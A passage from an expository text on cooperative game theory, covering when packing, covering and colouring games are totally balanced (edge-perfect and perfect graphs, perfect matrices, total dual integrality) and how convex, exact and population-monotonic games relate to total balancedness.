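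This no longer holds if we add a worker who belongs only to project 4. When this worker leaves, projects 1, 2 and 3 remain. Any two of them share a worker, so the remaining workers can run only one project and earn 1. They would earn 3/2 if they could run each project at half strength. The requirement that every worker has at least two projects therefore cannot be dropped.

When workers may have more than two projects, an edge-perfect graph is no longer necessary for total balancedness. For example, the game in which a single worker can complete one of three projects is totally balanced, but its graph is a triangle, which does not have the Kőnig property.

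### The difficulty of recognising them

An odd cycle without chords, such as a triangle, lacks the Kőnig property. To reduce a larger graph to such a cycle, we have to delete all the vertices outside the cycle by choosing edges that do not touch it. This is possible exactly when each vertex outside the cycle has a neighbour also outside it. *Sobre caracterizaciones estructurales de clases de grafos relacionadas con los grafos perfectos* (Safe, 2011) calls an outside vertex whose neighbours all lie on the cycle a *savior*, because it prevents the reduction. The fourth vertex of the paw is a savior of the triangle.

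Safe proves that a graph without isolated vertices is edge-perfect exactly when no choice of edges reduces it to an odd cycle without chords or to the complete graph on four vertices. *Forbidden subgraphs and the König-Egerváry property* (Bonomo, Dourado and colleagues, 2013) is the journal publication of this result. The result leaves only two kinds of obstruction, but it does not make the search for them fast, because a graph can have exponentially many odd cycles.

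Leoni, Dobson and Nasini (2013) proved in *A characterization of edge-perfect graphs* that a graph is edge-perfect exactly when every odd cycle without chords has a savior that is either a vertex with a single neighbour or one of two non-adjacent vertices whose only neighbours are the same two vertices. They also proved that recognising edge-perfect graphs and recognising the matrices of totally balanced packing games are both co-NP-complete.

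A problem is in *co-NP* if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is co-NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. A polynomial-time test for totally balanced packing games would therefore imply that P = NP.

To give a short proof that a packing game is not totally balanced, one can present a coalition S whose subgame has an empty core. Computing v(S) directly may be hard, but linear programs can bound it from above. If S completes a project with block B, it can earn at most 1 plus the fractional optimum for S∖B. If the largest of these bounds over all blocks B inside S is below the fractional optimum for S, the subgame on S has an empty core. This check succeeds when S is a smallest coalition with an empty core, because every S∖B then has a nonempty core and earns exactly its fractional optimum.

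### Smaller classes with fast tests

Some independent set games satisfy stronger conditions that are easy to check. A vertex is *pendant* if it has only one neighbour, and an edge is pendant if it has a pendant end. A pendant vertex represents a project that needs only one worker. *On the Convexity of Independent Set Games* (2019) proves that an independent set game is convex exactly when every non-pendant edge touches a pendant edge.

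In *On the Population Monotonicity of Independent Set Games*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found a larger class that is also easy to recognise. A *population monotonic* scheme divides each coalition's value among its members so that nobody's payoff falls when the coalition grows. The division for a coalition S is always in the core of the subgame on S, because the members of any smaller coalition R within S share v(R) on their own and receive at least as much in S. Any game with such a scheme is therefore totally balanced.

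An independent set game has a population monotonic scheme exactly when its graph meets two conditions:

- Every vertex is at most two steps from a pendant vertex.
- Non-pendant edges that touch no pendant edge do not touch one another.

The paw satisfies both conditions, but its game is not convex because edge 12 touches no pendant edge. In the game's scheme, worker 34 receives 1 in every coalition they join. Worker 12 receives 1 whenever worker 13 or worker 23 is present, since 12 and 13 can together complete project 1, and 12 and 23 can together complete project 2. Workers 13 and 23 receive nothing.

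Some totally balanced games are not in the second class. For example, the independent set game on a cycle of length four is totally balanced because the graph is bipartite, but it has no population monotonic allocation scheme because the graph has no pendant vertices.

### Nonlinear objectives

*Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* extends the integer-optimum theorem from packing games in which the projects' earnings add up to ones in which projects can reduce one another's earnings. Let f(z) be the value of a plan z, which gives the level z(j) ≥ 0 of each project j. Plans may use fractions, whole numbers or both, and must respect the workers' limits as before. An empty plan earns 0, and every project can be run alone at level 1.

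The main condition is that f is *individually subadditive*:

f(z) ≤ the sum of z(j)f(j) over all projects,

where f(j) is the value of running project j by itself at level 1. In other words, combining projects never produces a bonus.

**Theorem (Du, Fang and co-authors).** Under this condition, the core is non-empty exactly when v(N) equals the optimal value of the linear program with p(j) = f(j). The core is then the set of optimal solutions of the program's dual.

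The earlier proof needs only one new step. Suppose the payoffs x give each block j at least f(j). If a coalition S carries out a plan z, its members receive at least the sum of z(j)f(j), because the plan uses no member beyond full capacity. By the condition, this sum is at least f(z), so S cannot do better alone. The dual constraints therefore still satisfy every coalition, and a core division exists exactly when the minimum total payoff under these constraints is v(N).

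One application is a matching game in which pairs of teams interact. Suppose players a and b can each form a team with c or d, and any team earns 1 when it operates alone. If two separate teams both operate, competition lowers their combined earnings from 2 to 2 − q, where q is between 0 and 1. Quadratic functions describe such interactions between pairs of projects, which here are teams. When each project is carried out in full or not at all, a quadratic objective is individually subadditive if and only if no pair of projects has a positive interaction.

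The linear program leaves out the interaction and has an optimal value of 2. With q = 0, all four players together earn 2, and paying each 1/2 gives a core division. With q = 1, one of the paper's examples, they earn only 1. A core division would have to give the teams ac and bd at least 1 each, so the core is empty. By the theorem, the core is empty for any positive q.

In all these cases, the linear program still has an optimal solution in whole numbers, which is to form two separate teams. With a nonlinear objective and indivisible projects, an integer optimum is therefore necessary for a core but no longer sufficient, because the actual value of the best plan must also equal the linear program's value.

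The condition on f rules out bonuses because they can raise v(N) above the linear optimum while leaving the core nonempty. For example, if the two teams help each other and earn 2 + q together, the linear optimum is still 2, and paying each player (2 + q)/4 is a core division.

Every subgame has the same form with fewer projects, so the game is totally balanced exactly when each coalition's worth equals the optimum of its own linear program. When projects are indivisible, this means that each coalition's worth must be the same as in an ordinary packing game where each project always earns f(j). Projects may interfere with one another in a totally balanced game of this kind, but every coalition must have a best plan in which they do not.

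## Perfect graphs, colouring games and permitted coalitions

Totally balanced covering games, unlike totally balanced packing games, have a complete description that a computer can check quickly. It comes from the theory of graph colouring and is easiest to reach through a game in which players share the cost of colours.

### Colouring games

Suppose each player needs a radio frequency, a machine or a time slot, and some pairs of players cannot share one. The *conflict graph* has a vertex for each player and an edge between any two players in conflict. A *colouring* gives every vertex a colour so that the two ends of each edge have different colours. In the *colouring game*, the cost c(S) of a coalition S is the smallest number of colours its members need. *Simple and Three-Valued Simple Minimum Coloring Games* (Musegaas, Borm and Quant, 2015) gives the example of a school timetable, where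 each colour is a time slot and two courses are in conflict if some student has chosen both.

A *clique* is a set of players who are all in conflict with one another. They need different colours, so a coalition needs at least as many colours as its largest clique has members, and it may need more. A graph is *perfect* if the minimum number of colours equals the size of the largest clique in every induced subgraph, which consists of some of the vertices and all the edges between them. Claude Berge introduced perfect graphs in the 1960s.

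**Theorem (Deng, Ibaraki, Nagamochi and Zang).** The colouring game is totally balanced exactly when the conflict graph is perfect.

Suppose the graph is perfect, and let K be a largest clique in a coalition S. Each member of K pays 1, and the rest of S pay 0. The charges add up to |K|, which equals c(S) because the graph is perfect. A smaller coalition U pays 1 for each of its members in K. Those members form a clique, so colouring U takes at least that many colours, and U therefore pays at most c(U). Hence the charges are a core division for S.

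Conversely, suppose the game is totally balanced. We show that every coalition S contains a clique of c(S) players. Remove players from S one at a time for as long as the cost stays at c(S), and let U be the coalition that remains. Removing any further player i lowers the cost to c(S) − 1. In a core division for U, the players other than i pay at most c(S) − 1, so i pays at least 1. This holds for every member of U, and the payments total c(U), so U needs at least as many colours as it has members. It never needs more, so it has exactly c(U) = c(S) members. If two of them had no conflict, they could share a colour and U would need fewer colours, so U is a clique.

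Deng and colleagues proved this theorem in 2000. The second half of the proof above shortens an argument by Hamers, Miquel and colleagues in *Coloring games with multi-located players* (2026).

### The five-cycle

Five players sit around a table, and each conflicts with both neighbours. Two colours would have to alternate around the table, which is impossible with an odd number of players, so the five need 3 colours.

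The pairs who do not sit next to each other are 13, 24, 35, 14 and 25. Each pair can share a colour, so it costs 1. Every player belongs to two of these pairs, so a core division would satisfy 2x(N) ≤ 5, and the players would pay at most 5/2, which is 1/2 less than the cost. Charging everyone 1/2 collects exactly 5/2 without overcharging any coalition, because at most two players can share a colour.

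If we add players 6, 7 and 8, who conflict with one another but with none of the first five, the eight players still need only 3 colours. Charging only the newcomers, 1 each, gives a core division. But the subgame on the first five players has an empty core, so the larger game is balanced without being totally balanced.

The newcomers pay the whole cost in every core division. Each newcomer can share a colour with any of the five pairs, so a newcomer and a pair together pay at most 1. Adding the 15 inequalities counts each player at the table six times and each newcomer five times. If the players at the table pay X in total and the newcomers pay 3 − X, then 6X + 5(3 − X) ≤ 15, so X is at most 0. The game is monotone, so no charge is negative, and X is 0.

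### The forbidden structures

A *hole* is an induced cycle of at least five vertices, which means that no edge joins two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. An *antihole* is the complement of a hole, with an edge wherever the hole has none and no edge wherever the hole has one. Holes and antiholes with an odd number of vertices are not perfect. On 2k + 1 vertices, with k ≥ 2, the numbers are:

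| Conflict graph | Largest clique | Colours needed | Most that charges can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd hole | 2 | 3 | 2 + 1/k |
| Odd antihole | k | k + 1 | k + 1/2 |

In a hole, at most k players can share a colour, so charges of 1/k each are acceptable to every coalition. In an antihole, at most two players can share a colour, so charges of 1/2 each are acceptable. By symmetry, no other acceptable charges recover more. The five-cycle is its own complement, so it appears in both rows.

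**Strong perfect graph theorem (Chudnovsky, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas).** A graph is perfect exactly when it contains no odd hole and no odd antihole.

Berge conjectured the strong perfect graph theorem, and its proof was published in 2006. For the colouring game, the theorem characterises the minimal coalitions with an empty core. If a coalition S has an empty core but every smaller coalition within S has a nonempty core, then S induces an imperfect graph whose proper induced subgraphs are all perfect. By the theorem, this graph is an odd hole or an odd antihole.

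A graph can have exponentially many holes, so the theorem does not immediately give a fast test. Chudnovsky, Cornuéjols, Liu, Seymour and Vušković found a polynomial-time algorithm for recognising perfect graphs in 2005. Bonomo-Braberman, Durán and colleagues describe a simpler, later method in *On some graph classes related to perfect graphs*. It searches for an odd hole in polynomial time, and running it on both the graph and its complement decides whether the graph is perfect. So we can test a colouring game for total balancedness in polynomial time, even though computing its costs is NP-hard for general graphs.

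Lovász had proved in 1972 that the complement of a perfect graph is perfect, a result known as the *perfect graph theorem*. Cliques of the complement are independent sets of the original graph, and a colouring of the complement divides the original vertices into cliques. A graph is therefore perfect exactly when, in every induced subgraph, the size of the largest independent set equals the smallest number of cliques that cover all the vertices.

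### Players with several jobs

Hamers and colleagues let each player own several vertices of the conflict graph. In their example, three universities teach courses for three companies. University 1 teaches companies A and B, university 2 teaches B and C, and university 3 teaches A and C. A university can teach both its courses at the same time, but a company cannot attend two courses at once. One university needs one time slot. Any two need two slots because they share a company, and all three together also need only two.

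No ordinary conflict graph produces these costs. Since each pair costs 2, every two players would have to be in conflict, and then all three would cost 3.

The second half of the proof above uses only the fact that a new player adds 0 or 1 to the cost of a coalition. This is still true when players own several vertices, so Hamers and colleagues prove more generally that a cost game with this property is totally balanced exactly when every coalition S contains a coalition T with c(T) = |T| = c(S). In the ordinary colouring game, T is a largest clique. For the three universities, T can be any pair, and charging 1 to each member of that pair gives a core division.

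If the conflict graph is perfect after we delete any edges between jobs of the same player, the game is totally balanced. The converse fails when, for example, three players own the jobs around a five-cycle in the order a, b, a, b, c. Each player needs one colour, each pair needs two and all three need three, so the game is additive. If four or five players own the five jobs, the total cost is still 3, but any three of the players own only part of the cycle and need at most two colours, so no coalition T meets the condition and the game is not totally balanced.

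### Perfect matrices

The colouring game is a covering game in which the players are the projects and each independent set of players acts as a worker who can represent all its members. The matrix of a covering game, with a row for each worker and a column for each project, is *perfect* if every corner of the region

z(j) ≥ 0 for every project j, and for each worker, the numbers z(j) of that worker's projects add up to at most 1

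has whole-number coordinates. This is the region of fractional plans for the packing game with the same matrix.

The *overlap graph* of the matrix joins any two projects that share a worker, so each worker's projects form a clique. We call the matrix a *clique matrix* if its rows are exactly the maximal cliques of the overlap graph, meaning those that no larger clique contains.

**Theorem (Chvátal).** Suppose every project has a worker, and no worker's set of projects is contained in another worker's. Then the matrix is perfect if and only if it is the clique matrix of a perfect graph.

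Both conditions are necessary. Suppose one worker has projects P and Q, another has Q and R, and a third has P and R. The overlap graph is a triangle, which is perfect, but its only maximal clique is PQR, and no worker has all three projects. The region has a corner at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). A fourth worker with all three projects would require the three numbers to total at most 1, which removes this corner and makes the other three rows redundant.

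**Theorem (van Velzen).** When every worker costs 1, a covering game is totally balanced exactly when its matrix is perfect.

Van Velzen proved this result in *Simple Combinatorial Optimisation Cost Games* (2005), using a theorem of Lovász about linear programs. Escalante and colleagues gave a shorter proof using the overlap graph. In their proof, we can leave out a worker whose projects all belong to another worker, because this changes neither the costs nor the region. Their proof then uses the earlier condition for total balancedness, that for every family T of projects, the largest number of disjoint blocks equals the smallest number of workers who can represent T.

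First suppose the game is totally balanced, and let T be a clique of the overlap graph. Any two projects in T share a worker, so the largest number of disjoint blocks is 1. One worker can therefore represent all of T. Every clique is contained in one worker's list of projects, so the matrix is a clique matrix.

For a clique matrix, the first number in the condition is the size of the largest independent set in T, because projects with disjoint blocks form an independent set. The second is the smallest number of cliques that cover T, because every clique lies within some worker's list. By Lovász's theorem, the two numbers are equal for every T exactly when the overlap graph is perfect. By Chvátal's theorem, the graph is perfect exactly when the matrix is perfect. Since every perfect matrix without redundant workers is a clique matrix, the same steps prove the converse.

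### Testing a covering game

The proof leads to a test that takes polynomial time in the size of the matrix:

- Remove every worker whose projects all belong to another worker.
- For every three workers, check that some worker has all the projects that belong to at least two of the three.
- Check that the overlap graph is perfect.

The second step tests whether the matrix is a clique matrix. Escalante and colleagues trace the use of such a check to Conforti. If the check fails for three workers, the projects that belong to at least two of them form a clique, since any two of these projects share one of the three workers, but no worker has them all. Conversely, suppose some clique of projects has no common worker, and take a smallest such clique. It has at least three projects. Leaving out each of three projects in turn gives three smaller cliques, each with a common worker. Every project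 in the original clique belongs to at least two of these three workers, so the check fails for them.

In the earlier example with workers a, b, c and d and projects P, Q and R, the first step removes a and d. The overlap graph is the path P–Q–R, which is perfect, so the covering game is totally balanced. The corresponding question for packing games is co-NP-complete.

The test requires equal costs. Suppose three workers with the project pairs PQ, QR and PR cost 1 each, and a fourth worker with all three projects costs 10. The matrix is perfect because the fourth row makes the others redundant. But the fourth worker is too expensive to use, so the game is the same as the taxi game for three passengers, whose core is empty.

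Demange and Deng (2010), in *Universally Balanced Combinatorial Optimization Games*, consider matrices for which the whole covering game has a nonempty core whatever the workers' costs. A result of Ding, Feng and Zang implies that deciding whether a matrix has this property is co-NP-complete, even when every worker has exactly two projects.

Every subgame has a nonempty core whatever the workers cost exactly when the matrix contains no square submatrix of odd size with exactly two ones in each row and column. Such a submatrix contains an odd cycle of projects and workers. If those workers cost 1 and all others are very expensive, the subgame on those projects is the vertex cover game on an odd cycle, which has an empty core. Conversely, if the matrix contains no such submatrix, a theorem of Fulkerson, Hoffman and Oppenheim shows that the covering programs always have whole-number optimal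 solutions, so every subgame has a nonempty core. Bonomo-Braberman and colleagues call matrices with no such submatrix *balanced*, but the name has no connection with balanced games.

### The core of a colouring game

Perfect matrices also determine the core of a colouring game on a perfect graph. Yoshio Okamoto proved in 2008 that the core consists of the weighted averages of the divisions that charge 1 to each member of a largest clique and 0 to everyone else.

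In a core division, no charge is negative, and the players in any independent set pay at most 1 together, because they can share a colour. The independent sets are the cliques of the complement, which is perfect by Lovász's theorem. By Chvátal's theorem, the region defined by these conditions therefore has corners with whole-number coordinates. At a corner, each player pays 0 or 1, and those who pay 1 form a clique, because two players without a conflict pay at most 1 together. The total charge in the region is therefore at most the size of the largest clique, which equals c(N). The core is the part of the region where the total reaches this maximum, so at each corner of the core, the members of one largest clique pay 1 each and the other players pay nothing.

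In an example from Musegaas and colleagues, five players are all in conflict except for the pairs 12, 23 and 34. The largest cliques are 135, 145 and 245, which give these corners of the core:

| Clique | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 145 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 245 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Player 5 conflicts with every other player and always pays 1. Players 1 and 2 together pay 1, and so do players 3 and 4.

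Bietenhader and Okamoto proved in *Core Stability of Minimum Coloring Games* (2006) that the core of a colouring game on a perfect graph is a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set exactly when every player belongs to a largest clique. Suppose three players are all in conflict and a fourth has no conflicts. The only core division is (1, 1, 1, 0). It does not dominate (1/2, 1, 1, 1/2), since only the fourth player prefers the core division and would have to pay 1 alone. They also proved that deciding whether a colouring game is exact is co-NP-complete, so this stronger property is much harder to test than total balancedness.

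### Total dual integrality

The proof for assignment games relied on total unimodularity, which many perfect matrices do not have. One example comes from the graph formed by a triangle abc and three more vertices, with x joined to a and b, y joined to b and c, and z joined to a and c. This graph is perfect. The two neighbours of x are joined, so x cannot lie on a hole. The same is true of y and z, which leaves only three vertices, too few for a hole. An odd antihole that is not itself a hole has at least seven vertices, and the graph has only six. The maximal cliques are abc, abx, bcy and acz. The rows for abx, bcy and acz and the columns for a, b and c form a submatrix with determinant ±2, so the clique matrix is not totally unimodular.

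A weaker property, total dual integrality, is sufficient. A system of inequalities Ax ≤ b is *totally dual integral* if, for every objective with integer coefficients and a finite maximum, the dual program has an integer optimal solution. The property depends on how the inequalities are written, not just on the region they describe. For example, x ≤ 1 and 2x ≤ 2 describe the same region, but when we maximise x, the optimal dual solution is 1 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

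If the system is totally dual integral and the numbers in b are whole, every corner of a bounded region has whole-number coordinates. To prove this, we take a corner and a whole-number objective for which it is the only optimum. We multiply the objective by a whole number large enough that the corner stays optimal when we add 1 to the coefficient of x(i). The maximum is whole before and after this addition, because b is whole and each dual problem has a whole-number optimal solution. The corner's i-th coordinate is the difference between the two maximums, so it is also whole.

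For a perfect graph, the system with one inequality per clique is totally dual integral. Each vertex has an integer weight, and negative weights can be treated as 0 because vertices with negative weight never help. The linear program maximizes the total weight of an independent set, allowing fractions, and its dual minimizes the number of cliques needed to cover each vertex at least as many times as its weight.

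Replacing each vertex with as many copies as its weight, with no edges between copies of the same vertex, gives another perfect graph, because the copies can share a colour and no clique contains two of them. By Lovász's theorem, the size of the new graph's largest independent set equals the smallest number of cliques that cover its vertices. A largest independent set that contains one copy of a vertex contains them all, so its size is the greatest weight of an independent set in the original graph. The cliques in the cover give an integer solution of the dual with the same value, so this solution and the independent set are both optimal. This also proves one direction of Chvátal's theorem, that the clique matrix of a perfect graph is perfect.

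Vazirani applies total dual integrality to what he calls the *stable set game*, where "stable set" means an independent set of vertices. The players are the vertices, not the edges as in the earlier independent set games, and an edge joins two players who cannot work together. A coalition earns the greatest total weight of an independent set among its members.

The ordinary core of this game is empty whenever an edge joins two players with positive weights, because each player must receive at least their own weight but the group earns less than the sum of all the weights. Vazirani therefore distributes the total among cliques instead of players. A coalition is satisfied if the full amounts given to all cliques containing at least one of its members add up to at least its worth. On a perfect graph, the distributions that satisfy every coalition are exactly the optimal dual solutions.

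Suppose two players, each with weight 1, cannot work together. The clique containing both receives 1. Each player alone counts the full 1, so their amounts add up to 2 although only 1 is available. The distribution therefore does not determine what to pay each person. This distribution is an ordinary core division of another game, the packing game in which the cliques are the workers and each vertex is a project that needs every clique containing it. The integer-optimum theorem then gives the same set of dual solutions.

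The program can have exponentially many inequalities, one for each clique. For perfect graphs, algorithms based on the *ellipsoid method*, a general technique for optimising over regions with very many constraints, still solve it in polynomial time. The same algorithms, applied to the complement of the graph, find a largest clique and therefore a core division of the colouring game.

### Which coalitions can be allowed to form

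So far, the matrix has described which workers each project needs, but we can also treat each project's workers as a coalition that can do business. In a *partitioning game*, each permitted coalition T has a fixed worth p(T). A coalition S can earn only by splitting into permitted coalitions, and v(S) is the greatest total worth it can reach this way. In an assignment game, for example, the permitted coalitions are the single players and the pairs of one seller and one buyer.

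Mamoru Kaneko and Myrna Wooders asked in 1982 which families of permitted coalitions guarantee a non-empty core whatever those coalitions are worth. Demange and Deng call such families *universally balanced*. Le Breton, Owen and Weber also took this approach in 1992.

**Theorem.** A family of permitted coalitions that includes every single-player coalition is universally balanced exactly when its incidence matrix, with a row for each player and a column for each coalition, is perfect.

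As in a packing game, a division of v(N) is in the core exactly when every permitted coalition T receives at least p(T), and the core is non-empty exactly when some partition of the players is worth as much as the best fractional schedule. In a fractional schedule, for each player, the weights of the permitted coalitions containing that player add up to 1.

Every corner of the region of fractional schedules is the only optimum for some choice of worths, so the core is non-empty for every choice of worths exactly when all corners have whole-number coordinates. Single-player coalitions can take up any weight the larger coalitions leave over, so the larger coalitions' weights only need to add up to at most 1 for each player. The definition of a perfect matrix uses this same region, and including the columns for single players does not affect whether the matrix is perfect.

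Universal balancedness also makes every subgame balanced. In the subgame on a coalition R, only the permitted coalitions inside R can form. Setting the weights of the others to 0 gives a region whose corners are also corners of the original region, so their coordinates are whole numbers too.

By Chvátal's theorem, the matrix is perfect exactly when the permitted coalitions meet two conditions:

- Any permitted coalitions that overlap in pairs all have a member in common.
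- The graph that joins every two overlapping coalitions is perfect.

Both conditions can be tested in polynomial time, as for covering games.

### Intervals, pairs and trees

Suppose the players are numbered from 1 to n and the permitted coalitions are the *intervals*, the groups of players with consecutive numbers. Let f(k) be the most that players 1 to k can earn, with f(0) = 0, and pay player k the difference f(k) − f(k − 1). These payments add up to f(n), which is v(N). The players from i to k together receive f(k) − f(i − 1). This is at least the worth of their interval, because players 1 to k can form that interval and let the first i − 1 players earn f(i − 1). The payments are therefore in the core whatever the intervals are worth, so by the theorem the incidence matrix is perfect.

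For example, let single players be worth 0, players 1 and 2 be worth 2, players 2 and 3 be worth 3, and all three be worth 4. Then f(1) = 0, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 4, so the payments are 0, 2 and 2.

A similar rule works when the players are the vertices of a tree and the permitted coalitions are the connected groups. We choose one player as the root and pay each player the most that player and everyone below can earn, minus the most that the branches directly below can earn separately. A connected group then receives the most that its highest member and everyone below that member can earn, minus the most that the branches below the group can earn. This difference is at least the group's worth.

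The three pairs among players a, b and c fail the first condition, because any two pairs share a player but no player belongs to all three pairs. If each pair is worth 1 and each single player is worth 0, this is the prize game, whose core is empty. The core can still be empty if the trio is also permitted, since the trio may be worth only 1.

If five players sit around a table and may pair up only with their neighbours, the permitted pairs meet the first condition, because no three of them all overlap one another. They fail the second condition because their overlaps form a five-cycle. If every pair is worth 1, the core is empty, as in any matching game on an odd cycle with equal edge values. When the permitted coalitions are single players and pairs, both conditions hold exactly when the graph of permitted pairs is bipartite, which agrees with the theorem on matching games.

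The answer changes if some players cannot act alone. Suppose the permitted coalitions of a, b, c and d are ab, ac, bc and abcd. The incidence matrix is not perfect because it contains the three pairs. But d belongs only to abcd, so every schedule must give that coalition the full weight of 1, and the whole game has a core whatever the coalitions' worths. A core division can take as much from d as is needed to satisfy the three pairs. For families like this one, the requirement is that the region of exact fractional partitions has only whole-number corners. Demange and Deng noted in 2010 that no polynomial-time test for this was known.

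## Examples that separate total balancedness from stronger properties

In a totally balanced game, every coalition can divide its own worth in a way that lies in the core of its subgame, but the divisions for different coalitions need not be related. Several stronger properties require them to be related, and games with three or four players are enough to show that total balancedness does not imply any of these properties.

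### Convex and exact games

A game is *convex* if v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all coalitions S and T. Equivalently, a player adds at least as much to a coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. A game is *exact* if, for every coalition S, some core division gives S exactly v(S).

**Theorem.** Every convex game is exact, every exact game is totally balanced, and every totally balanced game is balanced.

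Suppose v is convex. For any order of the players, giving each player the value they add to the group before them produces a core division, by the same argument as for entropy with the inequalities reversed. If the members of a coalition S come first, they receive exactly v(S) in total, so the game is exact.

Suppose v is exact, and take any coalition R. Some core division gives R exactly v(R). The payoffs to R's members in that division add up to v(R) and give every smaller coalition inside R at least its worth, so they form a core division of the subgame on R. Since R was arbitrary, v is totally balanced. Every totally balanced game is also balanced, because the whole game is one of its own subgames.

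None of these inclusions holds in reverse. The earlier four-player game with a total of 3/2 is balanced but not totally balanced. The three-player game in which single players are worth 0, pairs 2 and the trio 3 is totally balanced but not exact. Its only core division is (1, 1, 1), which gives each player 1 instead of the 0 they are worth alone.

Kroupa and Studený recall that a game is exact when it is the minimum of some of its own core divisions. A totally balanced game is also a minimum of additive games, but some of these may total more than v(N). For the three-player game, they include (2, 2, 0) and its two rearrangements, which each total 4, while v(N) = 3.

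An exact game that is not convex has at least four players. To see why three are not enough, let x be a core division of an exact game with players a, b and c in which a receives exactly v(a). The pairs ab and ac each receive at least their value, and together they receive x(N) + x(a) = v(abc) + v(a), so v(ab) + v(ac) ≤ v(abc) + v(a). The other convexity conditions for three players concern disjoint coalitions, and every totally balanced game satisfies them.

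A glove game with four players can be exact but not convex. Players 1 and 2 each own a left glove, players 3 and 4 each own a right glove, and a matching pair sells for 1. A coalition's worth is the smaller of its numbers of left and right gloves, so the game is the minimum of the additive games (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Both sum to v(N) = 2, so both are core divisions. Every coalition receives exactly its worth in at least one of them, so the game is exact. It is not convex, because player 4 adds 1 to player 1 alone but nothing to players 1 and 3 together.

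Kroupa and Studený conjecture that a game v is exact if and only if both v and its *anti-dual* are totally balanced. The anti-dual gives each coalition S the value v(N∖S) − v(N).

### Marginal games

Suppose the members of a coalition T are already working together. The *marginal game* relative to T is the game among the remaining players in which the worth of a coalition S is v(T ∪ S) − v(T), the amount that S adds to T.

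**Theorem.** A game is convex exactly when all its marginal games are totally balanced.

Martinez-Legaz, in *Some Characterizations of Convex Games*, proves this by showing that superadditivity of the marginal games is already enough. If v is convex, then for any coalitions A and B outside T,

v(T ∪ A) + v(T ∪ B) ≤ v(T ∪ A ∪ B) + v(T ∪ (A ∩ B)).

Subtracting 2v(T) from both sides shows that the marginal game is convex, and therefore totally balanced and superadditive.

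Conversely, suppose every marginal game is superadditive. Take any coalitions S and S′, and let T be their intersection. The players in S∖T and those in S′∖T form disjoint coalitions in the marginal game relative to T, so

[v(S) − v(T)] + [v(S′) − v(T)] ≤ v(S ∪ S′) − v(T).

Adding 2v(T) to both sides gives the condition for convexity.

When T is empty, the marginal game is the original game, so the theorem requires at least total balancedness. The three-player game in which coalitions of one, two and three players have values 0, 2 and 3 shows that it requires more. Every subgame of this game has a non-empty core. But when T = {a}, the marginal game has an empty core, because b and c each add 2 to a separately but only 3 together.

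Martinez-Legaz also restates convexity with balanced collections that allow overtime. The players who belong to every coalition in a collection may work more than full time, while the weights for everyone else in the group P still add up to 1. Let Λ be the total of all the weights and T the set of players common to all the coalitions. A game is convex exactly when every such collection satisfies

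v(P) ≥ the sum of λ(S)v(S) over the collection − (Λ − 1)v(T).

The last term subtracts what the overworked players could earn by themselves in their extra hours. If no player belongs to every coalition, this is the inequality for total balancedness. If the coalitions ab and ac each have weight 1, player a works twice, and the inequality is v(abc) ≥ v(ab) + v(ac) − v(a).

Another characterisation, by Einy and Shitovitz, is that a totally balanced game is convex exactly when, for every coalition S inside a coalition T, each core division for S extends to one for T without changing the payoffs in S. In the three-player game, a and b can split their 2 as (2, 0), but that division does not extend to all three players. In the glove game, every core division for a smaller coalition extends to all four players, but not always to the coalitions in between. For example, players 1 and 3 can take 1/2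 each, but if player 4 joins them, the only core division gives player 1 everything.

Convexity is rare among the standard examples. According to *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes*, Solymosi and Raghavan proved that an assignment game is convex only if each player can gain from trading with at most one other player. *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games* (Xiao, Zhang and Fang, 2026) shows that a flow game with one arc per player is convex exactly when all the routes from source to sink can carry their full capacities at once, where a route's capacity is the smallest capacity among its arcs.

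If all the routes can run at full capacity at once, a coalition earns the total capacity of the routes it owns completely. The game is then a sum of games, one for each route, in which the route's owners earn a fixed amount together and nothing if one is missing. Each of these games is convex, so their sum is too. In the glove game, the routes cannot all run at full capacity. Its network has two parallel arcs from the source to a middle point and two more from there to the sink, all of capacity 1. The four routes have a total capacity of 4, but only 2 units can flow. In any convex flow game, routes that merge cannot branch again. Xiao and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for convexity.

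### Schemes under which nobody loses

Players in a totally balanced game may still have reason to keep others out. A newcomer may raise the total value but change the bargaining so that an existing member gets less.

Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, introduced schemes that avoid this. A *population monotonic allocation scheme* gives each member i of each non-empty coalition S a payoff x(S,i) such that:

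- the payoffs in S add up to v(S);
- if S is inside T, then x(S,i) ≤ x(T,i) for every member i of S.

As noted for independent set games, every game with such a scheme is totally balanced, because each coalition's payoffs are in the core of its own subgame.

Every convex game has a scheme. We fix an order of all the players and, in each coalition S, pay each member the amount they add to the members before them. When S grows, a member's set of predecessors grows or stays the same, so by convexity their payoff does not fall. Averaging over all orders gives the *Shapley value* of each subgame, and these values also form a scheme. Andreescu and Šunić (2007) also prove this last result in *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games*.

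Even in a convex game, a reasonable rule for dividing a coalition's worth can give a player less when the coalition grows. When single players are worth 0, Tijs's *τ-value* gives each member a share proportional to what the coalition would lose if that member left. In a four-player convex game from Andreescu and Šunić, this rule gives a core division in every subgame. Yet player 1 receives 12/7, about 1.71, when players 1, 2 and 3 share 4, and only 18/11, about 1.64, when all four share 6.

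Sprumont also proved that a game in which single players are worth 0 has a scheme exactly when it is a sum of monotone games that each have a *veto player*, without whom every coalition is worth 0. Any other game can be reduced to this case by subtracting an additive game. Given a scheme, let the game for player i assign x(S,i) to each coalition S that contains i, and 0 to every other coalition. These games are monotone because payoffs never fall as coalitions grow, and they add up to v. Conversely, given such a sum, we get a scheme by paying the whole worth of every coalition in each game to a fixed veto player of that game, then adding up the payments.

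New members may join an insurance pool at any time, so Blier-Wong and Lauzier study two rules that a pool can adopt when it forms, without knowing who might join later. One shares the gains in proportion to costs, and the other uses *Arrow–Debreu prices*, which are the prices of a payment in each possible scenario.

### Three players and four gloves

**Theorem (Sprumont).** Every totally balanced game with three players has a population monotonic allocation scheme.

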